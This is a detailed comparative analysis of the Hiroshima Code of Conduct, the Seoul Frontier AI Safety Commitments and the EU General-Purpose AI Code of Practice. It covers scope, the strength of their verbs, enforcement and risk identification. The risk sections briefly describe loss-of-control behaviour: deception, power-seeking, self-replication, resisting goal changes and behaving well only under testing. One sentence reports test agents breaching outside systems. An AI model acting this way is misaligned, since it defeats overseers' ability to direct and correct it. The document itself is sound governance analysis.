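# The Hiroshima Code of Conduct, the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments and the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice compared duty by duty

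## Where the three documents come from and how to compare a duty across them

The Hiroshima Code of Conduct, the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments and the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice are international documents on how developers of the most capable AI models should manage risk. The Group of Seven (G7) governments issued the Hiroshima Code in October 2023, sixteen companies agreed to the Seoul Commitments in May 2024, and independent experts completed the EU Code in July 2025. All three deal mainly with general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They cover how developers look for ways a model could cause serious harm, test it, guard it against theft, decide whether to release it, and tell the public or the authorities about it.

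Several companies work under all three documents, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. These three agreed to the Seoul text, signed the EU one, and appear in the list of Hiroshima reports that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, keeps online. The documents share much of their vocabulary, and a company can sometimes use the same work for all three. But the OECD warns on the page with that list that taking part in its reporting scheme does not amount to compliance with other frameworks, or to equivalence with them.

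### Authors and structure

The governments of the G7 wrote the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* and issued it on 30 October 2023, under Japan's presidency. The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. The eight-page text has a preamble and 11 numbered actions, which begin with evaluating risks and end with protecting personal data and intellectual property. Each action opens with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Invest in and implement robust security controls", followed by explanation and examples. The G7 addresses the actions to organisations developing "the most advanced AI systems", and counts companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies as possible endorsers.

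An organisation can show publicly how it applies the Hiroshima Code by answering a questionnaire called the Hiroshima reporting framework. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page dates the first version to February 2025, and the OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026 (OECD, 2026). The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* refers to both of the other documents. A note to its question on risk thresholds cites the Seoul Commitments, and the EU Code is one of the frameworks respondents can tick.

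The Seoul Commitments are promises companies make about their own conduct. The UK and South Korean governments, which hosted the AI Seoul Summit, announced the text and the 16 companies that had agreed to it on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page records that four more companies were added later. The text is about a thousand words long in the copy held by AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). It has a preamble and eight paragraphs, numbered I to VIII and grouped under three "outcomes". Paragraphs I to V cover risk management, paragraph VI covers internal accountability, and paragraphs VII and VIII cover transparency. The companies' main task was to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, in France. A safety framework is a written policy on how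 a company assesses severe risks, what limits it sets and what it does when a model reaches one.

The EU Code is based on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which provides for codes of practice to help providers of general-purpose models show they meet their duties under Articles 53 and 55. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) page describes the Code, published on 10 July 2025, as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared "in a multi-stakeholder process". It has three separately authored chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable general-purpose models. Most of the overlap with Hiroshima and Seoul is in the Safety and Security chapter.

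That chapter alone is 40 pages long. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) divides it into ten recitals, which state principles of interpretation, and ten commitments, which are split into numbered measures. A glossary and four appendices follow. Under each commitment, the drafters list the articles of the AI Act that it serves. The AI researcher Matthias Samwald, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake chaired the working groups, with six vice-chairs.

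### The White House text behind the shared phrases

Much of the wording shared by the Hiroshima Code and the Seoul Commitments predates both. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists them, starting with red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and ending with building AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

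The administration wanted the text to have influence abroad, and in the same document it promised to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". The fact sheet of that day, preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists 20 countries that the administration had already consulted, including every other G7 member and South Korea. According to the fact sheet, the commitments should also "support and complement" Japan's Hiroshima Process.

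Three passages side by side show how far the wording travelled:

| Subject | White House, July 2023 | Hiroshima Code, October 2023 | Seoul Commitments, May 2024 | EU Code, safety chapter, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securing the model | "safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights" | "limiting access to proprietary and unreleased model weights" (action 6) | "safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights" (preamble) | "Protection of unreleased model parameters" (Appendix 4.2) |
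| Public reporting | "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" | "capabilities, limitations and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" (action 3) | "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" (preamble) | No matching phrase |
| Outside reports of flaws | "bounty systems, contests, or prizes to incent the responsible disclosure of weaknesses" | "bounty systems, contests, or prizes to incentivize the responsible disclosure of weaknesses" (action 2) | "incentivize third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities" (preamble) | "competitive bug bounty programs" (Appendix 4.5) |

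The borrowing goes further than these phrases. Action 6 of the Hiroshima Code shares 20 consecutive words on insider threats with the White House text. The "current best practices" that the companies affirm in the Seoul preamble are the eight White House commitments, lightly edited and in their original order. All seven of the White House companies were among the 16 at Seoul. A second round of White House commitments, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), had already repeated the paragraph on model weights unchanged in September of that year. Neither the G7 nor the Seoul companies credit the White House in their texts, but this much identical wording can hardly be a coincidence.

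Three Hiroshima actions have no numbered counterpart among the White House commitments: action 5 on governance and risk management policies, action 10 on technical standards, and action 11 on data and intellectual property. The Seoul commitments take their preamble from the White House text, but the thresholds and safety framework in their numbered paragraphs have no equivalent there. The EU safety chapter is mostly new, but its description of cyber risk still runs from vulnerability discovery through exploits to "operational use", a sequence that first appears in the White House text.

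Because of this shared ancestry, a phrase that appears in both Hiroshima and Seoul is weak evidence that two sets of drafters separately arrived at the same duty, since both were probably copying. The edits are more informative. In the White House text, companies "commit to establishing" the bounty systems in the table, or to adding AI systems to the bounty programmes they already run. In the Hiroshima Code, organisations "are encouraged to consider, for example, facilitating" outside reports by such means. The Hiroshima Code kept the list of bounties, contests and prizes almost intact but weakened the duty from setting up a programme to considering one. Elsewhere the G7 added to the original, for instance by including the risk of models "training other models" alongside the risk of models copying themselves.

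### What the verbs mean

As the bounty example shows, the verb can matter more than the noun. Of the several verbs the G7 uses in the Hiroshima Code, "are encouraged to" is the weakest, and an organisation may leave out what follows it without departing from the text. "Should" is the usual verb and states what the G7 expects. "Commit to" sounds strongest, but governments wrote the sentence and the organisations that supposedly commit were not parties to it. It occurs mainly in action 1, on the risks that testing should cover, and in action 8, on research. It seems to be left over from the White House text, in which companies made the commitments themselves. In practice it has force only for an organisation that endorses the Hiroshima Code, and even then the whole document remains "voluntary guidance", as the G7 calls it in the opening paragraph. The only "must" in the eight pages concerns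 states and their human rights obligations.

The Seoul Commitments use "will" in all eight numbered paragraphs, for duties such as assessing risks, setting out thresholds and explaining mitigations, but they use "should" for many of the details. Under paragraph II, a company *will* set thresholds for intolerable risk, but it *should* define them with input from trusted actors, including its home government "as appropriate". A company that sets its thresholds alone therefore meets the first duty but not the second. Neither the Seoul nor the Hiroshima text defines "appropriate", so each company judges what is appropriate.

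In the EU Code, signatories "commit to" ten general commitments and "will" carry out the measures beneath them. The important difference is in the glossary. Samwald and colleagues define three terms that build on one another:

- "Best practice" is what providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best way to assess and mitigate those risks at a given time.
- "State of the art" is the forefront of research, governance and technology, and "goes beyond best practice".
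- "Appropriate" means "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether by best practice, by the state of the art or by something more innovative still.

Recital (a) raises the standard set by the last definition. Signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. The word "often" leaves signatories some discretion, and another recital makes the effort proportionate to the risk. Some measures leave them much less discretion. For model evaluations, signatories promise "at least state-of-the-art" methods outright.

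The Hiroshima Code and the EU Code use "appropriate" differently for monitoring after release. Under action 2 of the Hiroshima Code, organisations should monitor for incidents and misuse "as and when appropriate". Under Measure 3.5 of the EU Code, signatories will conduct "appropriate post-market monitoring". A developer that only reads user complaints could call that appropriate under the Hiroshima Code, based on its own judgement of the risk. Under the EU Code, it would have to defend the choice as suitable and necessary for catching systemic risks. If it relied on complaint-reading as a best practice, it would also need a justification on file for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers. The word "appropriate" creates no such record-keeping duty in the Hiroshima Code.

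The EU Code's glossary defines "including" to mean that the items that follow are a minimum. The G7 set no such rule for "includes" and "for example" in the Hiroshima Code.

### Five questions for each duty

Five questions help show whether two similar sentences impose the same duty: who must act, what must they do, by when, who sees the result, and how would anyone notice a failure? Comparing only the wording usually covers only the first two, and so misses many differences that appear in the other three.

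To make the answers concrete, we use an invented example of a US company that reports under the Hiroshima Code, has agreed to the Seoul Commitments and has signed the EU Code. On 1 March 2027 it will place a new general-purpose model on the EU market. Training the model took 3 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, three times the level above which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. The model is closed-weight, meaning customers can use it but the company does not share the weights, which are the model's learned numbers. Anyone who obtained a copy of the weights could run the model without the company.

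Staff training on risk procedures is a small duty that works well for trying out the questions. Under the last sentence of Hiroshima action 5, organisations should establish "policies, procedures, and training" so that staff know their duties and the organisation's risk management practices. The closest wording in the EU Code is in Measure 8.3, on a "healthy risk culture". One sign of such a culture listed there is that anonymous surveys find that staff "understand the Signatory's Framework", meaning its safety framework. At first sight, the two passages describe the same duty.

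The documents already differ on who must act. The Hiroshima sentence covers staff in general. The binding part of Measure 8.3 covers people with assigned responsibilities for managing systemic risk, and the broader word "staff" appears only in the examples. The Seoul Commitments include no promise to train anyone, though under paragraph VI the companies assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources", and a well-resourced risk team will presumably know the procedures.

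The Hiroshima Code explicitly calls for training. Signatories of the EU Code promise to promote a healthy risk culture and to take appropriate measures so that the responsible people take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to systemic risk. The survey result is one example of evidence, and a signatory could offer something else instead. The EU Code mentions staff training only in Appendix 4.4, where the training is about recognising and reporting insider threats, such as an employee who tries to steal the model weights. A signatory may replace that training only with a measure that achieves the same awareness.

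Neither text sets a deadline for training staff in the risk procedures. The insider-threat course is more urgent because it is one of the security measures that protect a model throughout its life. The hypothetical developer cannot put the course off until its launch in March 2027, because its unreleased weights need protection well before then.

The audiences differ more sharply. Question 4b in the first version of the Hiroshima questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, covered whether and how relevant staff are trained in governance policies and risk management practices. In response, OpenAI's public *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) lists role-specific training, an onboarding course for new hires, yearly compliance refreshers for all staff, and written guidance. Under the EU Code, the developer must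 describe its security mitigations, and so its insider-threat training, in the Model Report it gives the AI Office for each model with systemic risk. It must also keep track of its risk culture measures and give the AI Office that information on request. Neither code requires the developer to make its training records public.

A failure could stay hidden for a long time under the Hiroshima Code. OpenAI's answer lists which courses exist, but not how many people attended or whether an engineer who took one would know how to respond to an alarming test result. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that every question has an answer and that the links work, but do not verify the substance. The OECD may delist an organisation whose actions prove inconsistent with its report, but someone else, perhaps a journalist or an employee who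 speaks out, would have to discover that first. The EU's AI Office can at least request the developer's records. For insider threats, signatories also promise to test their personnel's integrity periodically, which might show the developer that a course is useless.

So the two duties overlap only in part, despite their similar wording. If the invented developer trains all its staff on its safety framework and surveys them afterwards, it satisfies the Hiroshima sentence and has good evidence for Measure 8.3, but the EU Code still requires it to provide a course on insider threats. If it starts from the EU Code, with that course and a clear message from its leadership about the framework, it may meet Measure 8.3 but still fall short of Hiroshima, because most of its staff have not been trained in how the company manages risk.

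## Which developers and models are covered, and what follows from a breach

A developer owes these duties only for models that meet the definitions. The G7, the Seoul companies and the EU legislature all meant to cover the most capable general-purpose AI. Only the EU set a numerical threshold, and only the EU gave a public authority the power to overrule a developer who thinks a model does not qualify.

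### Three definitions of the most capable models

The G7 did not define "the most advanced AI systems" beyond saying that the phrase includes the most advanced foundation models (large models that others adapt to many uses) and generative AI systems. Each organisation therefore decides for itself whether the Hiroshima Code covers it.

At Seoul, the companies promised to manage the risks of "frontier AI". TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* reproduces the definition, which covers general-purpose AI that does many kinds of work well and can "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Because the definition compares a model with other companies' models, the threshold rises whenever somebody builds a better one. A model that counted as frontier AI in May 2024 would almost certainly not count in late 2026.

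The EU's category is the model with systemic risk. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, a model belongs in the category if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission's *General FAQ* on the scope of the rules describes high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which is very nearly the Seoul test.

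EU law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations in total, whereas the Seoul Commitments contain no such presumption. Under EU law, the provider then has to prove that the model lacks these capabilities, and the Commission doesn't have to prove that it has them.

Compute is only a rough proxy for a model's capability, but a company can calculate it before anyone has tested the model. The company does this calculation itself, however, and in November 2026 The Future Society and two other civil society groups asked EU leaders for the means to verify what providers declare, including their compute use (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

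The Commission must adjust the threshold when technology makes that necessary, but as of 27 July 2026 Article 51 still sets it at 10^25. Frontier models now use more training compute than when the threshold was set, so the EU category can include models that a Seoul signatory could reasonably regard as second-tier.

### Notification and the chapters of the EU Code

The European Commission's text of *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after its model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". The second trigger matters more in practice, because a company that has reserved the chips for a training run above 10^25 operations already knows the run will pass that threshold, so it should not wait for training to finish.

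When it submits the notification, the provider may argue that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. Making this argument does not suspend the extra duties. According to the European Commission, a provider whose arguments succeed stops being subject to them only when it learns of the decision. If the arguments fail, the duties apply from the day the model met the threshold.

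The Commission may designate a model as having systemic risk even if nobody has notified it of the model. It may also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. A provider can ask the Commission to reassess such a designation, but only after at least six months and only for new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

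Below this category there is a lower boundary. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain an indicative test: a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission allows exceptions in both directions, and the guidelines do not bind the courts. Taken together, the two boundaries and the open-source rules decide which chapters of the EU Code matter to a provider:

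| Model on the EU market | Transparency chapter | Copyright chapter | Safety and Security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, no systemic risk | Yes | Yes | Optional |
| General-purpose, no systemic risk, free and open-source | No | Yes | Optional |
| With systemic risk, open or closed | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Three cases

The invented developer's model is well over the EU threshold, so all three chapters of the EU Code apply. As a US company, the developer must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before the launch on 1 March 2027. If it fixed its training budget in the spring of 2026, the two-week notification period arguably began then, almost a year before any European customer could use the model. The EU Code excuses a model from some duties if it is no riskier than one already assessed, but the model still counts as having systemic risk.

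It is doubtful whether the Seoul Commitments cover the same model. If several rivals offer much stronger models by March 2027, the developer could decide in good faith that its model no longer matches the most advanced ones and is not frontier AI. It would not have to tell anybody. It could make the same argument to the Commission, but it would need "sufficiently substantiated" evidence, and the Commission could reject the argument. Under the Hiroshima Code, the developer also decides for itself whether the model is covered, although leaving its main commercial model out of its public report would look odd.

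Suppose the company also publishes the weights of a smaller model, trained with 10^24 operations, under a free licence. That is ten times the Commission's indicator for a general-purpose model and a tenth of the level that triggers the presumption. *Article 53* exempts the company from drawing up technical documentation for the authorities or for businesses that build on the model, provided that the weights, the architecture and information on usage are public. The company must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. For this exemption, the Commission does not accept a licence that involves monetisation.

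A customer that trains this small model further becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original compute, here about 3.3 × 10^23 operations, and it then has to document only its own changes. The Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments would not normally cover a model of this size unless it performed as well as the best models. An open-weight model with systemic risk gets none of the EU exemptions for open models.

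The hardest case arises if the developer trains another model with more than 10^25 operations and gives it only to its own engineers. The Seoul Commitments fairly clearly cover this model if it is capable enough to count as frontier AI. Under paragraph I, companies assess risks throughout a model's life, including before and during training where appropriate, and the UK government described the agreement as a promise not to "develop or deploy" models whose risks nobody can sufficiently mitigate. The Hiroshima actions also cover design and development.

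It is less certain whether the AI Act applies, because its duties fall on providers, meaning those who place a model on the EU market. The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that a company normally does this when it builds a model into its own AI system and makes that system available or puts it into service. It exempts models used purely for internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for third parties, people's rights are unaffected and the model has no systemic risk. The developer's internal model does have systemic risk, so the exemption does not cover it.

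Even without the exception, the rule itself may not apply. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out the arguments on both sides. The arguments for coverage rest on the provisions about systems that a company puts into service itself, users located in the EU and output used there. The arguments against it rest on two exemptions, one for systems and models whose sole purpose is scientific research and development, and one for research, testing and development before a product reaches the market.

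The first exemption seems a poor fit for a model that writes code for commercial products every day, because research is then not its sole purpose. The second fits better where staff are only testing the model. The Act is also harder to apply to a purely American deployment than to one in which engineers in Dublin or Paris use the model. Lawyers are now arguing about this, after AI agents under test at several companies got into outside systems in 2026. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) and *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) both report doubts about how far the Act reaches. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative answer.

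The gap is narrower for the model due in March 2027. Because the developer intends to sell the model in the EU, it has duties under the Safety and Security chapter to assess and secure the model well before release. Some duties therefore apply during the months of internal use before the launch.

### Who has accepted what

A company agrees to the Seoul Commitments by adding its name to the governments' list, and to the EU Code by sending the AI Office a form signed by someone senior enough to bind the company. Organisations don't sign the Hiroshima Code, but they show publicly that they apply it by reporting through the OECD. The European Commission lists 21 signatories of the EU Code and names xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, separately.

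| Position in late 2026 | Developers |
|---|---|
| Agreed to Seoul and signed the EU Code | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI |
| Agreed to Seoul and signed only the EU Safety and Security chapter | xAI |
| Agreed to Seoul, not on the EU list | G42, Inflection AI, Magic, Meta, Naver, NVIDIA, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute; from China, MiniMax, Zhipu.ai and 01.AI |
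| Signed the EU Code, not among the Seoul companies | AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER |
| Neither | Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, all from China |
| Report under Hiroshima | Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, among others |

Magic, MiniMax, NVIDIA and 01.AI are the four later additions to the Seoul list, which the UK government last updated on 7 February 2025. Eleven of the 20 Seoul companies are not on the EU list. The EU list is a poor guide to who builds the most capable models, because many of the 13 companies that signed only the EU Code are small or specialised, and the Commission does not mark which of them also took on the Safety and Security chapter.

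xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show the Commission by means other than the Code that it meets its legal duties on transparency and copyright. The company had called the copyright provisions an overreach.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced the decision in July 2025 and objected that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect* records the company's broader complaint that the rules stifle innovation.

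Meta's objection that the Code goes beyond the AI Act has some merit. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity. It does not mention giving outsiders access. But according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories promise independent evaluators free access to their most capable model versions, unless the evaluators already have access to an equally safe model.

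Meta's objection is answered by the fact that the Code is only one way of complying. The Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, confirmed that the Code is adequate for demonstrating compliance. They did not make each measure compulsory, so a company that dislikes the measure on evaluators can decline to sign and propose another way to comply. Kaplan's point about legal uncertainty is weaker, because refusing the Code probably adds to it. Meta has to design its own proof of compliance without knowing whether the Commission will accept it. As for innovation, the duties in the Act apply to Meta whether it signs or not, so refusing can spare it only what the Code adds.

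The Chinese developers, including the three that agreed to the Seoul Commitments, have not signed the EU Code either. The Act can still apply to them, because the Commission counts a download as a way of placing a model on the market, and its powers apply wherever a provider has its headquarters, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. But enforcement could be difficult if a company has no staff or revenue in Europe and has published its weights, since the Commission can hardly recall files that thousands of people have already copied.

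### What backs each text

No authority can fine a company just for departing from the Hiroshima Code or the Seoul Commitments. The Seoul text has no equivalent to the OECD's power to delist an organisation, and it assigns nobody to check whether companies keep their promises. A company that breaks those promises risks criticism from the press, its customers and the governments that announced the commitments.

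Signing the EU Code is also voluntary, and a signatory may withdraw at any time. The legal duties in Articles 53 and 55 apply to companies whether or not they sign or later withdraw, so they bind Meta as much as OpenAI. Signing mainly changes how a company proves that it complies. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing, the Commission will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code. Non-signatories must report their measures and explain why these are sufficient, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point. They can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

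Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act, as the Code's opening objectives state. Under Article 53, providers may rely on a code of practice until there is a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Only compliance with such a standard creates a presumption that a provider meets its duties. The invented developer could carry out every measure in the Code and still be found to have infringed the Act, though the Commission would have to explain why a code it had approved was not enough. The copyright chapter offers even less protection, since signatories must still comply with EU and national copyright law, which the courts interpret.

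The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over model providers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply. Through the AI Office, it can now demand information, require access to a model for evaluation, and order a provider to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission still describes technical talks with providers as its "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

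Outsiders can prompt an investigation. The European Commission's notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a confidential whistleblower tool for people who work with providers and a separate channel for businesses that build on someone else's model. Authorities therefore have at least one more way to learn of a failure that would stay hidden under the Hiroshima Code.

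The European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million figure applies only when turnover is below €500 million. The 7% ceiling quoted in some press reports is for prohibited uses of AI, such as certain kinds of manipulation.

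The Commission can fine a provider only if it acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission must first share its preliminary findings and give the provider a chance to respond, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. When it sets the fine, the Commission must take into account commitments made under a code of practice. The article does not specify whether having signed a code makes the fine smaller or larger. A provider that kept most of its commitments would presumably benefit from having signed, while one that ignored them might not.

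The AI Office also promised that, during the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. That year is over, so the invented developer will not benefit. Its new model also does not qualify for the transition period for older models, which gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. If the company still sells a model from 2024, it has five months longer to bring that model into compliance than the new one.

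The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed parts of the AI Act. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists no change to the duties of model providers. According to the law firm, the main delay concerns high-risk AI systems, such as those for recruitment or medical devices, for which duties now start in December 2027 or August 2028. The Omnibus also widened the AI Office's remit to include certain AI systems that a provider builds on its own model.

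Within weeks of gaining its new powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia on 24 August 2026, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The Commission's list of signatories has only 22 names, counting xAI, so some of the recipients had probably not signed the Code.

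In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers in the EU, found the requests' title, "Simple request for information", misleading. He thought the AI Office expected companies to have already checked whether their models met the criteria, prepared their documentation, appointed a representative and either signed the Code or complied in another way. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

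Under the European Commission's text of *Article 91*, such a request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company can be fined for failing to comply with the request, even if its models turn out to meet the rules. The invented developer should expect such requests around its launch and needs records to support its answers.

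As of 5 December 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal case against a model provider. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December or January. Both companies have signed the EU Code, so the cases would show how much protection signing it gives.

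## Identifying the risks

Once a developer knows which texts cover its model, it has to work out what could go wrong with the model. The Hiroshima Code lists seven kinds of risk for developers to consider. The EU Code specifies four risks and adds a procedure for finding others, while the Seoul Commitments leave the choice to each company. Much of the later work depends on this step, because a developer is unlikely to set limits, run tests or build safeguards for a risk it has not identified.

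### What each text tells a developer to look for

Under action 1 of the Hiroshima Code, organisations "commit to devote attention to the following risks as appropriate" when they design and carry out tests. The list has seven items: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; offensive cyber capabilities; risks to health and safety, including interference with critical infrastructure; models that copy themselves or train other models; societal risks such as bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law; threats to democratic values and human rights, such as disinformation; and events that set off a chain reaction affecting up to "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". The words "as appropriate" let an organisation skip an item it considers irrelevant. Action 1 also includes a general duty to identify risks, which extends beyond these seven.

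The Seoul companies named no risk domains. In the text held by AGORA, they promise a safety framework "focused on severe risks" and thresholds for such risks, but they do not define "severe". Paragraph I is a little wider because the companies promise to assess "the risks" of their models, not just the severe ones. A company could keep these promises by looking only at biological weapons or by also looking at election interference. Under paragraph II, thresholds should come with specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk, and these examples are the best clue to which risks a company chose to cover.

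In the EU Code, Samwald and colleagues fix four "specified systemic risks" that a signatory must identify for every model with systemic risk, even if it finds one of them far-fetched:

- CBRN: the model enables attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials.
- Loss of control: humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks.
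- Harmful manipulation: the model enables the strategic distortion of what people do or believe, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

Signatories must also search for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

In the table below, "named" means that the text lists the risk among those a developer must look at. "Left to the developer" means that a general duty could cover the risk, but the developer judges whether it does. "Absent" means that no duty in the text covers the risk.

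| Risk | Hiroshima Code | Seoul Commitments | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Named | Left to the developer | Named |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Named | Left to the developer | Named |
| Self-replication, training other models | Named | Left to the developer | Named, as causes of loss of control |
| Loss of control by other routes, such as deception | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | Named |
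| Disinformation | Named | Left to the developer | Left to the developer, as an example to consider |
| Large-scale manipulation | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | Named |
| Harm to critical infrastructure | Named | Left to the developer | Named for cyber-attacks, otherwise an example to consider |
| Bias and discrimination | Named | Left to the developer | Left to the developer, as an example to consider |
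| Privacy | Named | Left to the developer | Left to the developer, as an example to consider |
| Chain reactions | Named | Left to the developer | Left to the developer, as a characteristic to check |
| Environmental damage | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | Left to the developer, as an example to consider |
| Concentration of power | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | Left to the developer, as an example to consider |
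| Small-scale harm, such as a leak of one person's data | Named | Left to the developer | Absent |

### Similar entries that call for different work

Hiroshima and the EU Code differ in some details even on the two rows where they agree. The G7's weapons example is about lower barriers to entry, including for non-state actors. The EU definition covers only *significantly* lower barriers, but it adds accidents and any significant increase in the damage an attacker could do. A developer that checks only whether a novice could obtain a weapon has covered the Hiroshima example, but the EU Code also requires it to consider how much the model would help an expert. The Hiroshima entry on cyber capabilities is broader than the EU's because it does not require attacks to be large or sophisticated. The G7 also notes that such capabilities have defensive uses and may belong in a system.

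Self-replication and loss of control differ more. The G7 entry concerns a model's capability to copy itself or train other models. Loss of control is an outcome, and self-replication is only one of eight possible causes in the EU definition, alongside deception, power-seeking and a model's resistance to having its goals changed. A model that behaves well only during testing is an EU concern, but it does not fit the Hiroshima entry if it never copies itself. Conversely, a model that trains a smaller model on an engineer's instructions fits the Hiroshima wording even though nobody has lost control. The EU drafters made this distinction on purpose. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues), the second of three drafts, explains that capabilities are not risks in themselves but should be considered when a provider analyses risks.

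Disinformation and harmful manipulation are also easy to confuse. Disinformation has to be false, but the EU defines manipulation by its method and target, so a chatbot that wins over a minister across many conversations with true but carefully selected facts could qualify. A tool that mass-produces crude fake news articles creates disinformation but may not manipulate anyone in the EU sense. The EU Code covers disinformation mainly through "false content", one of the examples a signatory considers in its wider search for risks. A developer that has counted how many false stories its model will write therefore has some evidence for the Hiroshima Code, but for the EU Code it also needs to know whether the model changes people's minds.

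Chain reactions are a separate risk in the Hiroshima Code, whereas EU signatories check every risk for its potential to cascade.

Of the risks on the G7 list, discrimination and privacy are the two that the EU Code weakens most. The G7 list names discrimination once and privacy twice, under societal risks and again under human rights. The EU Code gives both as examples that signatories "will draw upon" when they compile their own list. The Code also mentions discrimination in two other places, as a possible source of systemic risk and in a remark that manipulation may exploit people's protected characteristics. But a signatory that has considered discrimination may conclude that it is not a systemic risk of its model, and then has no further duties on discrimination under the safety chapter.

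The Hiroshima Code is not necessarily stricter in practice, because an organisation can decide that testing for discrimination is not "appropriate" without following any procedure. A signatory to the EU Code must follow a procedure before deciding this.

### The EU procedure step by step

Measures 2.1 and 2.2 of the EU Code set out the procedure for identifying risks. A signatory must complete it in full at least before placing the model on the market.

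1. The developer lists the risks that could come from the model and might be systemic, starting from the five broad types. It draws on general information, such as research literature, incident databases, forecasts and interviews, and on what it knows about this model and similar ones, including near misses. It also takes into account relevant information from the AI Office and the scientific panel.
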